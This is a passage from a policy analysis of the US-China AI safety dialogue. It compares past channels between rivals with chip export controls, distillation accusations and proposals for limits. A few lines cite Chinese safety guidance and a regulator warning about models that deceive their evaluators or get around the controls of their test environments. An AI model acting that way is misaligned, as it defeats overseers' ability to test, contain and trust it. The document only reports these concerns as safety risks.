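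The same governments meet Russians in person elsewhere. The ten parties to an agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, including Russia, have held an in-person conference every year since the agreement took effect in 2021. The agreement is narrower and much less prominent than the Arctic Council, and attending its meetings sends less of a political message. That may explain why the meetings have continued, although the parties also have a legal commitment to each other, which the Arctic Council does not provide.

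### How New START came apart

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. To check each other's weapons, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications about the weapons' location and condition by February 2023, an average of almost six notifications a day. They kept implementing the treaty through years of bad relations, which the Deep Cuts Commission takes as a sign that both thought it served their interests.

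The routine broke down in stages:

- In March 2020, both sides paused inspections because of the pandemic.
- In August 2022, Russia barred inspections of its sites, saying that its own inspectors had trouble getting access to American ones, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*.
- In November 2022, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission in Egypt at the last minute. Russian officials said the order came from the highest "political level", Arms Control Today's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* reports.
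- In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty, although it had no clause that allowed a suspension.
- In June 2023, the United States stopped sending its own notifications in response, but also offered talks on nuclear risks without preconditions. Russia had shown no sign of accepting by late November.
- In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied.
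- On February 5, 2026, the treaty expired.

The inspections first stopped because of the pandemic, not politics, and the two countries were still arguing about how to restart them when the war made agreement much harder. The pandemic also weakened the Arctic Council by getting its members used to meeting online. A routine that lapses for nonpolitical reasons may be easy to leave suspended when relations get worse.

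Cooperation between the two powers ended in stages. After Putin's announcement, the State Department expected Russia to keep to the warhead limits and continue giving notice of missile launches, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Both were in Russia's interest, because exceeding the limits would have started an expensive arms race and a missile test without warning could look like an attack. The inspections and data sharing stopped. These reveal information to the other side and bring little direct benefit to the side that provides it. Liang reports that days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov promised that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. This amounts to an informal reciprocal limit, but neither country can inspect the other's weapons to check it.

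Russia and the United States both gave reasons for letting New START end. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) defends the 2023 suspension partly by citing problems in how the treaty was working. American officials complained that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, and Trump said he wanted a better one. China refused to join disarmament talks at this stage. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that by August, the United States and Russia had gone six months without a treaty or a dialogue to replace it.

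The only official opening since then came in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the full text, in which China, Russia and the United States promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but give no date, agenda or participants. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, but neither proposal is in the declaration.

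### Why the space station kept going

The International Space Station has two main halves, one American and one Russian, and neither can operate alone. NASA's *The International Space Station* explains that the Russian half provides all the propulsion for staying in orbit and avoiding debris. The American half sends the Russian half some of its electricity, uses gyroscopes to keep the station pointing the right way, and handles most communication with the ground. Neither agency trains its crew to run the other's half without help from a colleague on board. Separating the halves would be difficult and dangerous.

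Russia threatened to leave the International Space Station in April 2022, when Dmitry Rogozin, the head of its space agency Roscosmos, said on state television that the decision to leave "has already been made" (Michigan Public, 2022). He promised a year's notice, but Russia never gave it. Putin replaced Rogozin in July, and NASA and Roscosmos signed an agreement that month to carry each other's crew members.

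The exchange is meant to keep at least one American and one Russian on the station even if one country has to ground its spacecraft, so the two countries made a new commitment to rely on each other five months after the invasion. The agencies have renewed the exchange four times, and the current head of Roscosmos says it now runs to 2030, according to Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлили перекрестные полеты на МКС*. NASA confirmed an extension in November 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

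Other joint space projects stopped. Michigan Public reports that the European Space Agency suspended its Mars rover mission with Russia, a decision one official called "painful". Russia stopped launching Soyuz rockets from the European spaceport in French Guiana. Europe needed Russian hardware to get the rover to Mars, but stopping only delayed the mission and endangered nobody. On the space station, a sudden break could have killed crew members within weeks or months, including some from the country that caused it.

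Neither country is comfortable with this dependence. An American cargo ship can now give the station a small push, but Russian thrusters still have to control the station's direction. NASA has hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will bring the station down after 2030. Mutual dependence may protect cooperation, but rivals would probably not choose it today. Washington and Moscow agreed to build the station together in the 1990s, when both hoped the rivalry was over.

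### Scientists who kept meeting, and a test in the desert

The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, with very little money and no hardware. Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for such meetings in 1955, and about 30 scientists attended the first one in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. The conferences continued through the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Vietnam War. In September 1968, participants met in Nice, weeks after Soviet tanks had entered Czechoslovakia.

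Noema credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing several treaties, including the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But their influence on the 1963 treaty was limited. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested placing sealed earthquake sensors in each other's countries to detect secret underground tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President John F. Kennedy that December. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty left out underground tests.

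Research on Track 2 suggests that this is fairly typical. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye of RAND found that unofficial security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia could change how participants thought, but that it was much harder to carry their ideas into official policy. Matthew Evangelista credits such contacts with more influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of exchanges between Soviet and Western scientists. He argues that the Soviet system made it hard for outsiders to reach the leadership, but that the ideas of those who did could quickly become policy. If China's system works similarly, access to a few senior people would matter more for a Track 2 dialogue there than broad support.

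In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union worked on how to measure the power of underground nuclear tests. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited such tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could tell from a distance whether a Soviet test was over the limit. Earthquake sensors outside the Soviet Union gave only a rough estimate, because the strength of the signal depends on the local rock.

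The American and Soviet governments agreed to let each other measure one nuclear test up close. Soviet scientists brought their instruments to Nevada for an explosion on August 17, 1988, and Americans did the same at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan on September 14. The Americans preferred to measure with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Both sides also recorded the explosions with earthquake sensors, so they could compare the methods. In 1990 they signed new rules for checking compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

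Bucknall and colleagues cite the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear tests at each other's sites, as cooperation despite intense rivalry. It was, but it is weak evidence that cooperation can survive a breakdown, because Reagan and Gorbachev had already signed a major missile treaty and relations were improving quickly. In 1986, when relations were worse, a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the test site in Kazakhstan, but the official experiment had to wait until relations improved.

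### What separates the channels that lasted?

The table compares the cases, and its ratings are judgements. "Daily operational need" means that something would soon stop working without the other side, not just that people use the channel every day.

| Channel | Political sponsor | Daily operational need | Cost of stopping | Visibility | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China military talks | Presidents and defence ministries | Low | Uncertain: a higher risk of accidents | High | Cut in August 2022; returned in stages from December 2023 |
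| US-China climate talks | Presidents and special envoys | Low | Low at first | High | Cut in August 2022; formal talks resumed in July 2023 |
| Arctic Council | Foreign ministries | Low, except for some research | Moderate: missing Russian data | Moderate | Halted in March 2022; partly recovered from June 2022 |
| New START | Presidents | Low, despite daily notifications | High but delayed: less knowledge of the other's weapons | High | Broke down from 2020; expired in February 2026 |
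| International Space Station | Space agencies, backed by governments | Very high | Immediate: danger to the crew and station | High | Continued |
| Pugwash conferences | No government in charge | None | Low | Low | Continued |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Reagan and Gorbachev | None | Low: a delay to the test treaty | High | Completed in 1988 |

The three channels affected by the invasion of Ukraine are the most useful to compare because they faced the same crisis at the same time. Only the space station carried on almost as before, and it is the only one whose loss would have caused immediate physical harm to both sides. Frequent contact doesn't explain the difference, since New START officials exchanged more messages than those in any other case here, yet the exchanges still ended, and nothing stopped working when they did.

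Pugwash outlasted the Soviet Union with neither mutual dependence nor a powerful sponsor, so a channel can survive without either. Perhaps governments saw little point in stopping it, as with the private AI dialogues. But low visibility does not explain survival in general, because the space station also survived and is the most famous project in the table.

Presidents were important in ending the gaps in dialogue but did not prevent them. Yaqi Li argues in China Focus that climate cooperation relied on presidents. That fits Trump's first term better than 2022, when Beijing suspended the climate talks despite Biden's strong support. His support may even have made the talks a more attractive target. Four months without presidential support would have mattered little in the Arctic, where no leader was trying to restore the council.

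In the Arctic, technical work resumed before ministers' meetings, which have yet to restart. Between the United States and China, the presidents first agreed to resume talks, then the generals and policy officials spoke, and the officers who discuss safety at sea did not meet until April 2024. A technical channel can therefore be the last to recover if each side treats it as a favour that its leaders must approve.

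How long a break in contact lasts seems to depend heavily on the dispute behind it. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan lasted less than a day, and China could end its protest when it wanted better relations. The war in Ukraine has lasted for years, and resuming normal work with Russia would look like accepting the war. The country that breaks off contact also varies. China did so in 2022, seven Western countries did so in the Arctic, Russia suspended New START, and the United States did not answer Putin's last offer. An American plan for AI talks that guards only against a Chinese walkout would not cover a break by the United States itself.

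Seven cases are too few to prove any of this. Even if each of the table's four characteristics could only be high or low, there would be 16 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover fewer than half of them. The cases are also well known because they succeeded or failed dramatically, while historians rarely write about committees that met every year without incident. The cases don't all test the same thing either, since Pugwash had to survive several crises and the Joint Verification Experiment only had to last a few months.

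### How AI differs from missiles, space stations and sea ice

Governments owned their nuclear weapons and ran the space station, so they could make commitments about both. But private companies develop most frontier AI. Noema argues that billions from large technology companies, together with national security concerns, have put AI development in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious". Two governments could keep talking through a crisis and still have little control over the systems they were discussing.

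Private ownership can also create ties that officials don't have to maintain. Bucknall and colleagues cite Microsoft's research laboratory in China, which opened in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI. But they note that American joint ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry, so a government that worries about relative gains might see such ties as strengthening its rival.

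AI has no equivalent of the space station's shared propulsion and power. If Washington or Beijing stopped answering the incident channel, its own models would keep running. The missile launch notices that Russia kept sending after 2023 are a more encouraging precedent, because they also protected the sender from a dangerous misunderstanding. An AI incident notice could do the same if the sending government learns of the incident in time.

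AI also changes much faster than the older technologies. China and the United States went 17 months between the suspension of their defence policy talks and the next round, and the ships and aircraft were mostly the same when officials returned. At the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, the software tasks AI agents can handle would grow between five and 19 times over the same period, and many of the officials' old definitions and test procedures might be useless. The treaty behind the Joint Verification Experiment took 16 years to come into force, which would be far too slow for AI.

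Software is also hard to count. New START gave every missile and bomber its own identification number, which inspectors could check on site. Someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and the copy may run in another country under another name. Chips and data centres are easier to count, but an inspector who counts them still cannot tell what they are used for. Even with direct access, American and Chinese testers would have no single measure of how dangerous an AI system is, whereas the scientists in Nevada and Kazakhstan had to measure one quantity and compare it with a limit of 150 kilotons.

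## How do chip controls, copying accusations and domestic politics strain the talks?

The disputes that interrupted earlier channels between rivals were usually about subjects outside the talks, such as Taiwan or the war in Ukraine. The US-China AI Dialogue has a harder problem because some of the worst disputes between the two governments are about AI itself. A dispute can end the dialogue if one government walks out, or make it useless if both keep attending but spend the time on complaints or avoid every important subject.

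### Chip controls

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Mint's *AI chip curbs trigger rare public fight* reports that the Biden administration limited exports of high-end chips and some of the tools for making them, and stopped other countries from selling such goods if they used American technology. Within weeks, the chip designer Nvidia released modified chips for China that needed no licence. Washington updated the rules a year later, and Nvidia modified its chips again.

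Trump has wavered on chip controls. His administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them in July. According to Semafor's *Debatable* (2025), White House adviser Kevin Hassett argued that China would develop its own chips if it couldn't get American ones. The best Nvidia chip that China can now buy with a licence is the H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few.

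Chinese companies could still rent access to advanced chips that they could not buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that earlier official guidance did not treat selling the use of computing power as an export. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

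The November 16, 2026 rule closes much of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a frontier model. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed in a data centre if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences. But Chinese companies can still rent capacity in the United States.

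The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and said the rule went against understandings between the two presidents, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry also asked to settle the matter through consultation, the newspaper reported. The exact terms of those understandings are uncertain. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. After the May summit, The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) found it unclear whether the United States had committed to such a freeze. With no written terms, each government can accuse the other of breaking the bargain. American officials complain that China has been slow to deliver rare earth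 magnets, and they present the chip rule as closing a loophole.

Officials have tried to keep chips out of the AI talks, a separation that a safe zone needs. After the New York meeting in September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. But in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry describes the AI talks as part of the economic and trade consultations, so they still involve the people who argue about trade.

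Beijing could suspend the Dialogue over chips, as it suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022, or attend and demand chips, much as its delegates did in Geneva. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong expected China to retaliate with targeted measures and keep the trade truce. One available measure was to reinstate its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension of that ban was due to expire on November 27, the same day the two governments had chosen for the next session of the AI Dialogue.

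### Accusations of copying

On September 8, 12 days before the New York talks, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that since at least late 2024 they have extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text that models process) through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

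The agencies also wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This turned a commercial complaint into an accusation against the Chinese government, whose representatives Washington was about to host.

The agencies list which models each company used and for what purpose, but they publish no account records or other evidence that outsiders could check. At least one detail looks wrong. They say that DeepSeek drew on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The general charge has other support. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude, though Anthropic competes with Alibaba and so is not a neutral source.

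China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. In a statement that Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports at length, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and said American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models extensively. It also accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private companies.

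The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The US agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate and object mainly to how the companies got access and what they took. The ministry says the restrictions are unfair but does not directly answer the claim that the companies evaded them.

The ministry ended by offering constructive talks on AI and threatening countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies under the pretext of fighting distillation. Beijing could evidently tolerate an accusation for the sake of the talks, but it might not tolerate sanctions. Shepard reports that American lawmakers are considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy unfairly. If Congress or the administration imposed them on the six companies, it would punish many of the developers whose models the Dialogue is supposed to make safer.

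Even without sanctions, the dispute makes some safety work harder. The agencies advised American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, and share what they learn about those users. A Chinese institute that put thousands of safety questions to an American model could look much like a distiller and might get altered answers. Joint testing already risked leaking techniques, and now each side has a specific reason to doubt the other's purpose.

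### What each side suspects the other of wanting

Chinese commentators fear that AI safety is another name for containment. The best-known example is the warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a broadcaster-linked account. In Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications makes a similar charge, saying that Washington treats commercial competition as a security matter to invent reasons for more sanctions.

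Their best evidence comes from Americans. In September Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for companies to slow frontier development for safety. He also warned in it that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, Lim and Kok report. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Amodei combined the slowdown with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what such a proposal offers a country that is behind. China's Foreign Ministry called appeals of this kind "fear-mongering". Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, has said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race.

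One reply is that China has its own reasons to want safer AI. Zhao points out that a Chinese standards committee's latest safety framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Korea Times, offers another reply. He argues that leaders who cannot see what the other side is doing about safety will assume it is doing nothing, and that each side will act out of self-interest.

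The containment argument is much stronger against some proposals than others. An incident channel would place the same requirements on both countries without slowing AI development in either. But a freeze on capabilities would lock in the American lead, and a limit on open-weight models would mainly restrict Chinese companies.

American sceptics argue that safety talks could slow the United States down and that China would be rewarded for promises nobody can check. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks that would help China catch up. Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues in *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) that officials should doubt whether guardrails without enforcement or verification would meaningfully constrain China. He also opposes any agreement that would weaken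 chip controls.

Harding's case is stronger if the American advantage is temporary. He cites analysts who think the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. Wong similarly says Beijing's priority is to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years. If they are right, Washington would be giving up an advantage it can use now in exchange for a promise it may never be able to verify.

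Supporters of the talks answer that Washington gains from them even if China promises nothing. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials believe the talks offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This answers Harding well but is awkward to say in public, because a Chinese official who is already suspicious of the talks would not be reassured to hear that Americans value them for revealing China's weaknesses.

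Harding's objection also applies mainly to a bargain that neither government has announced. At the September summit, the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel but did not trade chips for either. His objection would be much more serious if they moved on to reciprocal limits, since each would then be giving something up because of the other's promise.

The Dialogue can avoid offending either group of critics by placing no limits on anyone and disclosing little. That would probably keep it going but leave the officials with very little to do.

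### Washington after the Nvidia affair

The chip rule came out of a political crisis in Washington. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after press reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has not reached a conclusion. Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips, and investigators are looking into whether it helped Chinese companies get them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

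Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). On December 1, House committee leaders questioned him behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), however, reports the testimony as an admission about Nvidia's own chips. At a Senate hearing two days later, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them.

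The affair also exposed a split in Trump's cabinet. On November 13 Bessent said publicly that his department and three others had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months, but that the decision belonged to Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* cites unnamed sources who say Lutnick resisted because the move could escalate trade tensions with China. Axios reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick about it in the White House, which the Commerce Department denies. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

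If the sources are right about Lutnick's motive, he held back a measure that would anger the other side, as a truce requires, and senators from both parties now want him to account for it. That is a bad sign for the AI talks, because any official who later delays a restriction to protect the AI Dialogue will know they could face the same demand.

The Commerce Department announced the chip rule three days after Bessent's criticism, and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent is therefore in charge of AI cooperation with China while also running a department that helped write the restriction China objects to most. This may help him in Washington by making it harder to call him soft on China, but it also gives people in Beijing who distrust the talks an obvious argument.

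Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the Nvidia scandal drove the rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University gives much the same explanation, blaming domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. They are probably right about the timing, but the policy already had plenty of support. In January, long before the scandal, the House had passed a bill to restrict remote access.

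The new Congress is unlikely to ease the pressure. Democrats take control in January, and Meeks plans public hearings on how advanced chips got to China. Republicans are just as firm. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that the two parties were "of one mind" on national security and that the door to China must be "slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congress could write chip controls into law, making it much harder for a president to relax or delay them for diplomatic reasons.

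### Two leaders and several Chinese agencies

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He meant it as reassurance, but it also describes the arrangement's main weakness, which is that it depends on the two leaders. Both presidents wanted calm in 2026, and their officials had a reason to produce results before each meeting. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Geneva dialogue did not survive the previous change of president.

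Xi also faces pressure, though much less of it is visible. Wong told The Business Times that the chip rule obliged Beijing to show before the summit that it would not be bullied. A Chinese leader could look weak if he carried on with AI talks as if nothing had happened, which makes some retaliation more likely even when he values the talks.

It is also unclear which Chinese agency is responsible for AI safety in dealings with the United States. The Foreign Ministry ran the Geneva talks, but He and the trade negotiators have since taken the lead, though the ministry still published the September summit results. Other bodies hold much of the technical knowledge. Zhao notes that the national cyberspace regulator warned on September 1 about models getting around the controls in their test environments, while a standards committee writes the guidance for developers.

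This arrangement can leave the talks with little substance, even if no one intends it. An American expert who asks how China tests for deceptive models might reach a trade official who has to refer the question to another agency. The commerce ministry also has conflicting jobs, since it issued the threats over distillation and chips and handles the consultations that include the AI talks.

### The companies that build the models

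Governments do not build most of the AI systems they are discussing. Lim and Kok say the new arrangements lack a key element, the private sector. Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher who thinks the incident channel would be easy to achieve, told them that the channel would change little about the competition because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

The gap matters most for promises about testing. The Korea Times cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any model over the past year. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer an AI service to the public, and Zhao says releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing right to follow a model through its development.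 American oversight is largely voluntary. The two governments could therefore agree on good testing standards, and many of their developers might still not follow them.

American companies already influence policy towards China from outside the talks, and they disagree about chip controls. Until his resignation, Huang was the most prominent opponent of the controls, and he visited the White House on September 29 to discuss AI safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Amodei wants to stop the chip sales that Huang defended, so neither is a neutral adviser on what the Dialogue should cover.

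Bringing companies into the talks would also cause problems. Anthropic would face Alibaba, which it accuses of fraud, and engineers from both would have good reason to say as little as possible. But without the companies, officials would be negotiating about systems they know mainly from what the developers choose to tell them.

### Why surviving the autumn proves little

The talks continued through a series of shocks, although China's government has broken off talks with the United States over smaller ones. Bessent and He discussed AI less than two weeks after the distillation accusation. Bessent said the Nvidia affair did not come up with the Chinese in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The chip rule was due to take effect on November 19, the day the two presidents met and talked about AI. Two days later, both governments still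 planned to hold the next session.

The intention to keep talking was most of what survived. Both governments have clearly reported only one round of the new Dialogue, the one in New York, and it is uncertain whether the November session took place. The Dialogue has not required major concessions from either country, so neither had much to gain by leaving.

Surviving a few months is weak evidence that a dialogue is robust, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a robust dialogue has a 95 percent chance of surviving any given three months, a fragile one has an 80 percent chance, and we start out thinking the two kinds equally likely. After three months of survival, the chance that the dialogue is robust is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent. After two years, it would be about 80 percent. Surviving a rough period is only slightly stronger evidence than surviving a calm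 one of the same length. If the autumn's shocks cut the three-month survival chances to 90 percent for a robust dialogue and 60 percent for a fragile one, the chance that a surviving dialogue is robust would be 60 percent.

The trade truce may also largely explain why the talks survived, since both governments wanted to preserve it and a walkout from the AI talks would have put it at risk. If so, the talks had little protection of their own from other disputes. The truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and the talks could suffer if it lapses.

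The chip rule has not had its full effect either. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days to obtain licences, so many of those companies may not lose computing power until around mid-February. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, which gives Beijing a reason to wait to see whether Washington softens it. When China held back in November, it may have been postponing its response.

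Taiwan has led Beijing to break off talks more often than any other subject, though none of the autumn's events involved it. China cited arms sales to Taiwan when it suspended the nuclear talks in 2024. Harding reported in September that a White House review was holding up more than $14 billion of arms for Taiwan, and that Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip".

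## What should a standing forum do, and how could it be built to last?

People who want the US-China AI Dialogue to continue disagree about what it is for. Some favour parallel action, in which each country improves safety at home and shares information, whatever the other does. Others want reciprocal limits, which each country would accept only if the other did. The choice determines how much the two sides would have to trust and check each other.

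### Parallel action

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects the most important decisions about AI safety to come from within each country, because each will address risks to itself regardless of what its rival does. He thinks talks can still help by spreading better ways to test models and by showing each government what the other is doing. Washington could also learn from China's mandatory registration and testing of models, which in his view has not dramatically slowed innovation there.

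Sheehan's approach doesn't require either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't simply believe them. But detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan describes the result as confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions. The approach also needs no verification, because neither side promises anything.

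His rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable is probably worth giving even to an adversary. The rule is sensible, but nobody can measure either percentage reliably, and an official who worries about relative gains will overestimate the gain in capability. His colleague Scott Singer proposes a more practical limit in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). The two sides would compare how they organise red teams, but would not reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge used in their tests.

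Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, also want the two sides to exchange information without bargaining. Each side would regularly update the other on its methods, and perhaps promise to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happened. They think even Paul Triolo's idea of agreeing on red lines is too ambitious for now, and would wait until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

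Parallel action works for precautions that a country wants anyway, but it does much less for those that would make the country lose ground to its rival. If both governments came to believe that developers should slow down for six months, neither would want to go first, and exchanging information would not solve that problem. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough and that governments would have to adapt quickly if so. By then, their officials would have no practice in negotiating limits, though they would have plenty in comparing tests.

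### Reciprocal limits

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire supports agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. But he thinks that China would be unlikely to keep such an agreement today and that nobody could verify compliance. For now, he would hold a narrow dialogue on safety and tighten chip controls as much as possible. This is a more cautious position than Brookings conveys when it presents him as an advocate of limits on both countries' AI.

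In May, McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind the United States, and he thinks stricter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then have a reason to negotiate, because even a modest restraint on much stronger American models would be valuable to it. It would also be afraid to cheat, since those models could help Washington detect cheating. McGuire dislikes the two alternatives he sees, which are to let China catch up and hope it behaves, or to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change minds in Beijing.

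This plan requires no trust, but it does require extensive verification, which is its weakest part. A superior American model might find signs of a secret training run, but nobody has shown that it could reliably. A larger lead would also give Washington less reason to accept limits, and Trump already cites the American lead as a reason not to slow down.

The pressure could also undermine the dialogue that McGuire wants to combine with it. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Triolo's warning that technical talks become harder when Americans publicly attribute China's progress to illicit copying and loopholes. The same article reports that the journalist Sebastian Mallaby would instead consider loosening chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. Sheehan, Singer and McGuire all reject that trade. Sheehan argues that a country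 that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

McGuire may be too pessimistic about what Beijing would accept. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. But MIRI has collected official statements that suggest more openness, including a 2023 document in which the Foreign Ministry supports discussing an international institution to govern AI within the UN framework. Supporting an institution that doesn't exist commits China to little, so these statements are weak evidence that it would accept inspections.

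The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, favours talks with China but no signed agreements. Its *AI Dialogue with China* describes two ways in which limits fail. A country can leave openly, as Japan did in 1934 when it pulled out of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships. By then, the other navies had spent years planning around those limits. A country can also stay in the agreement and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention.

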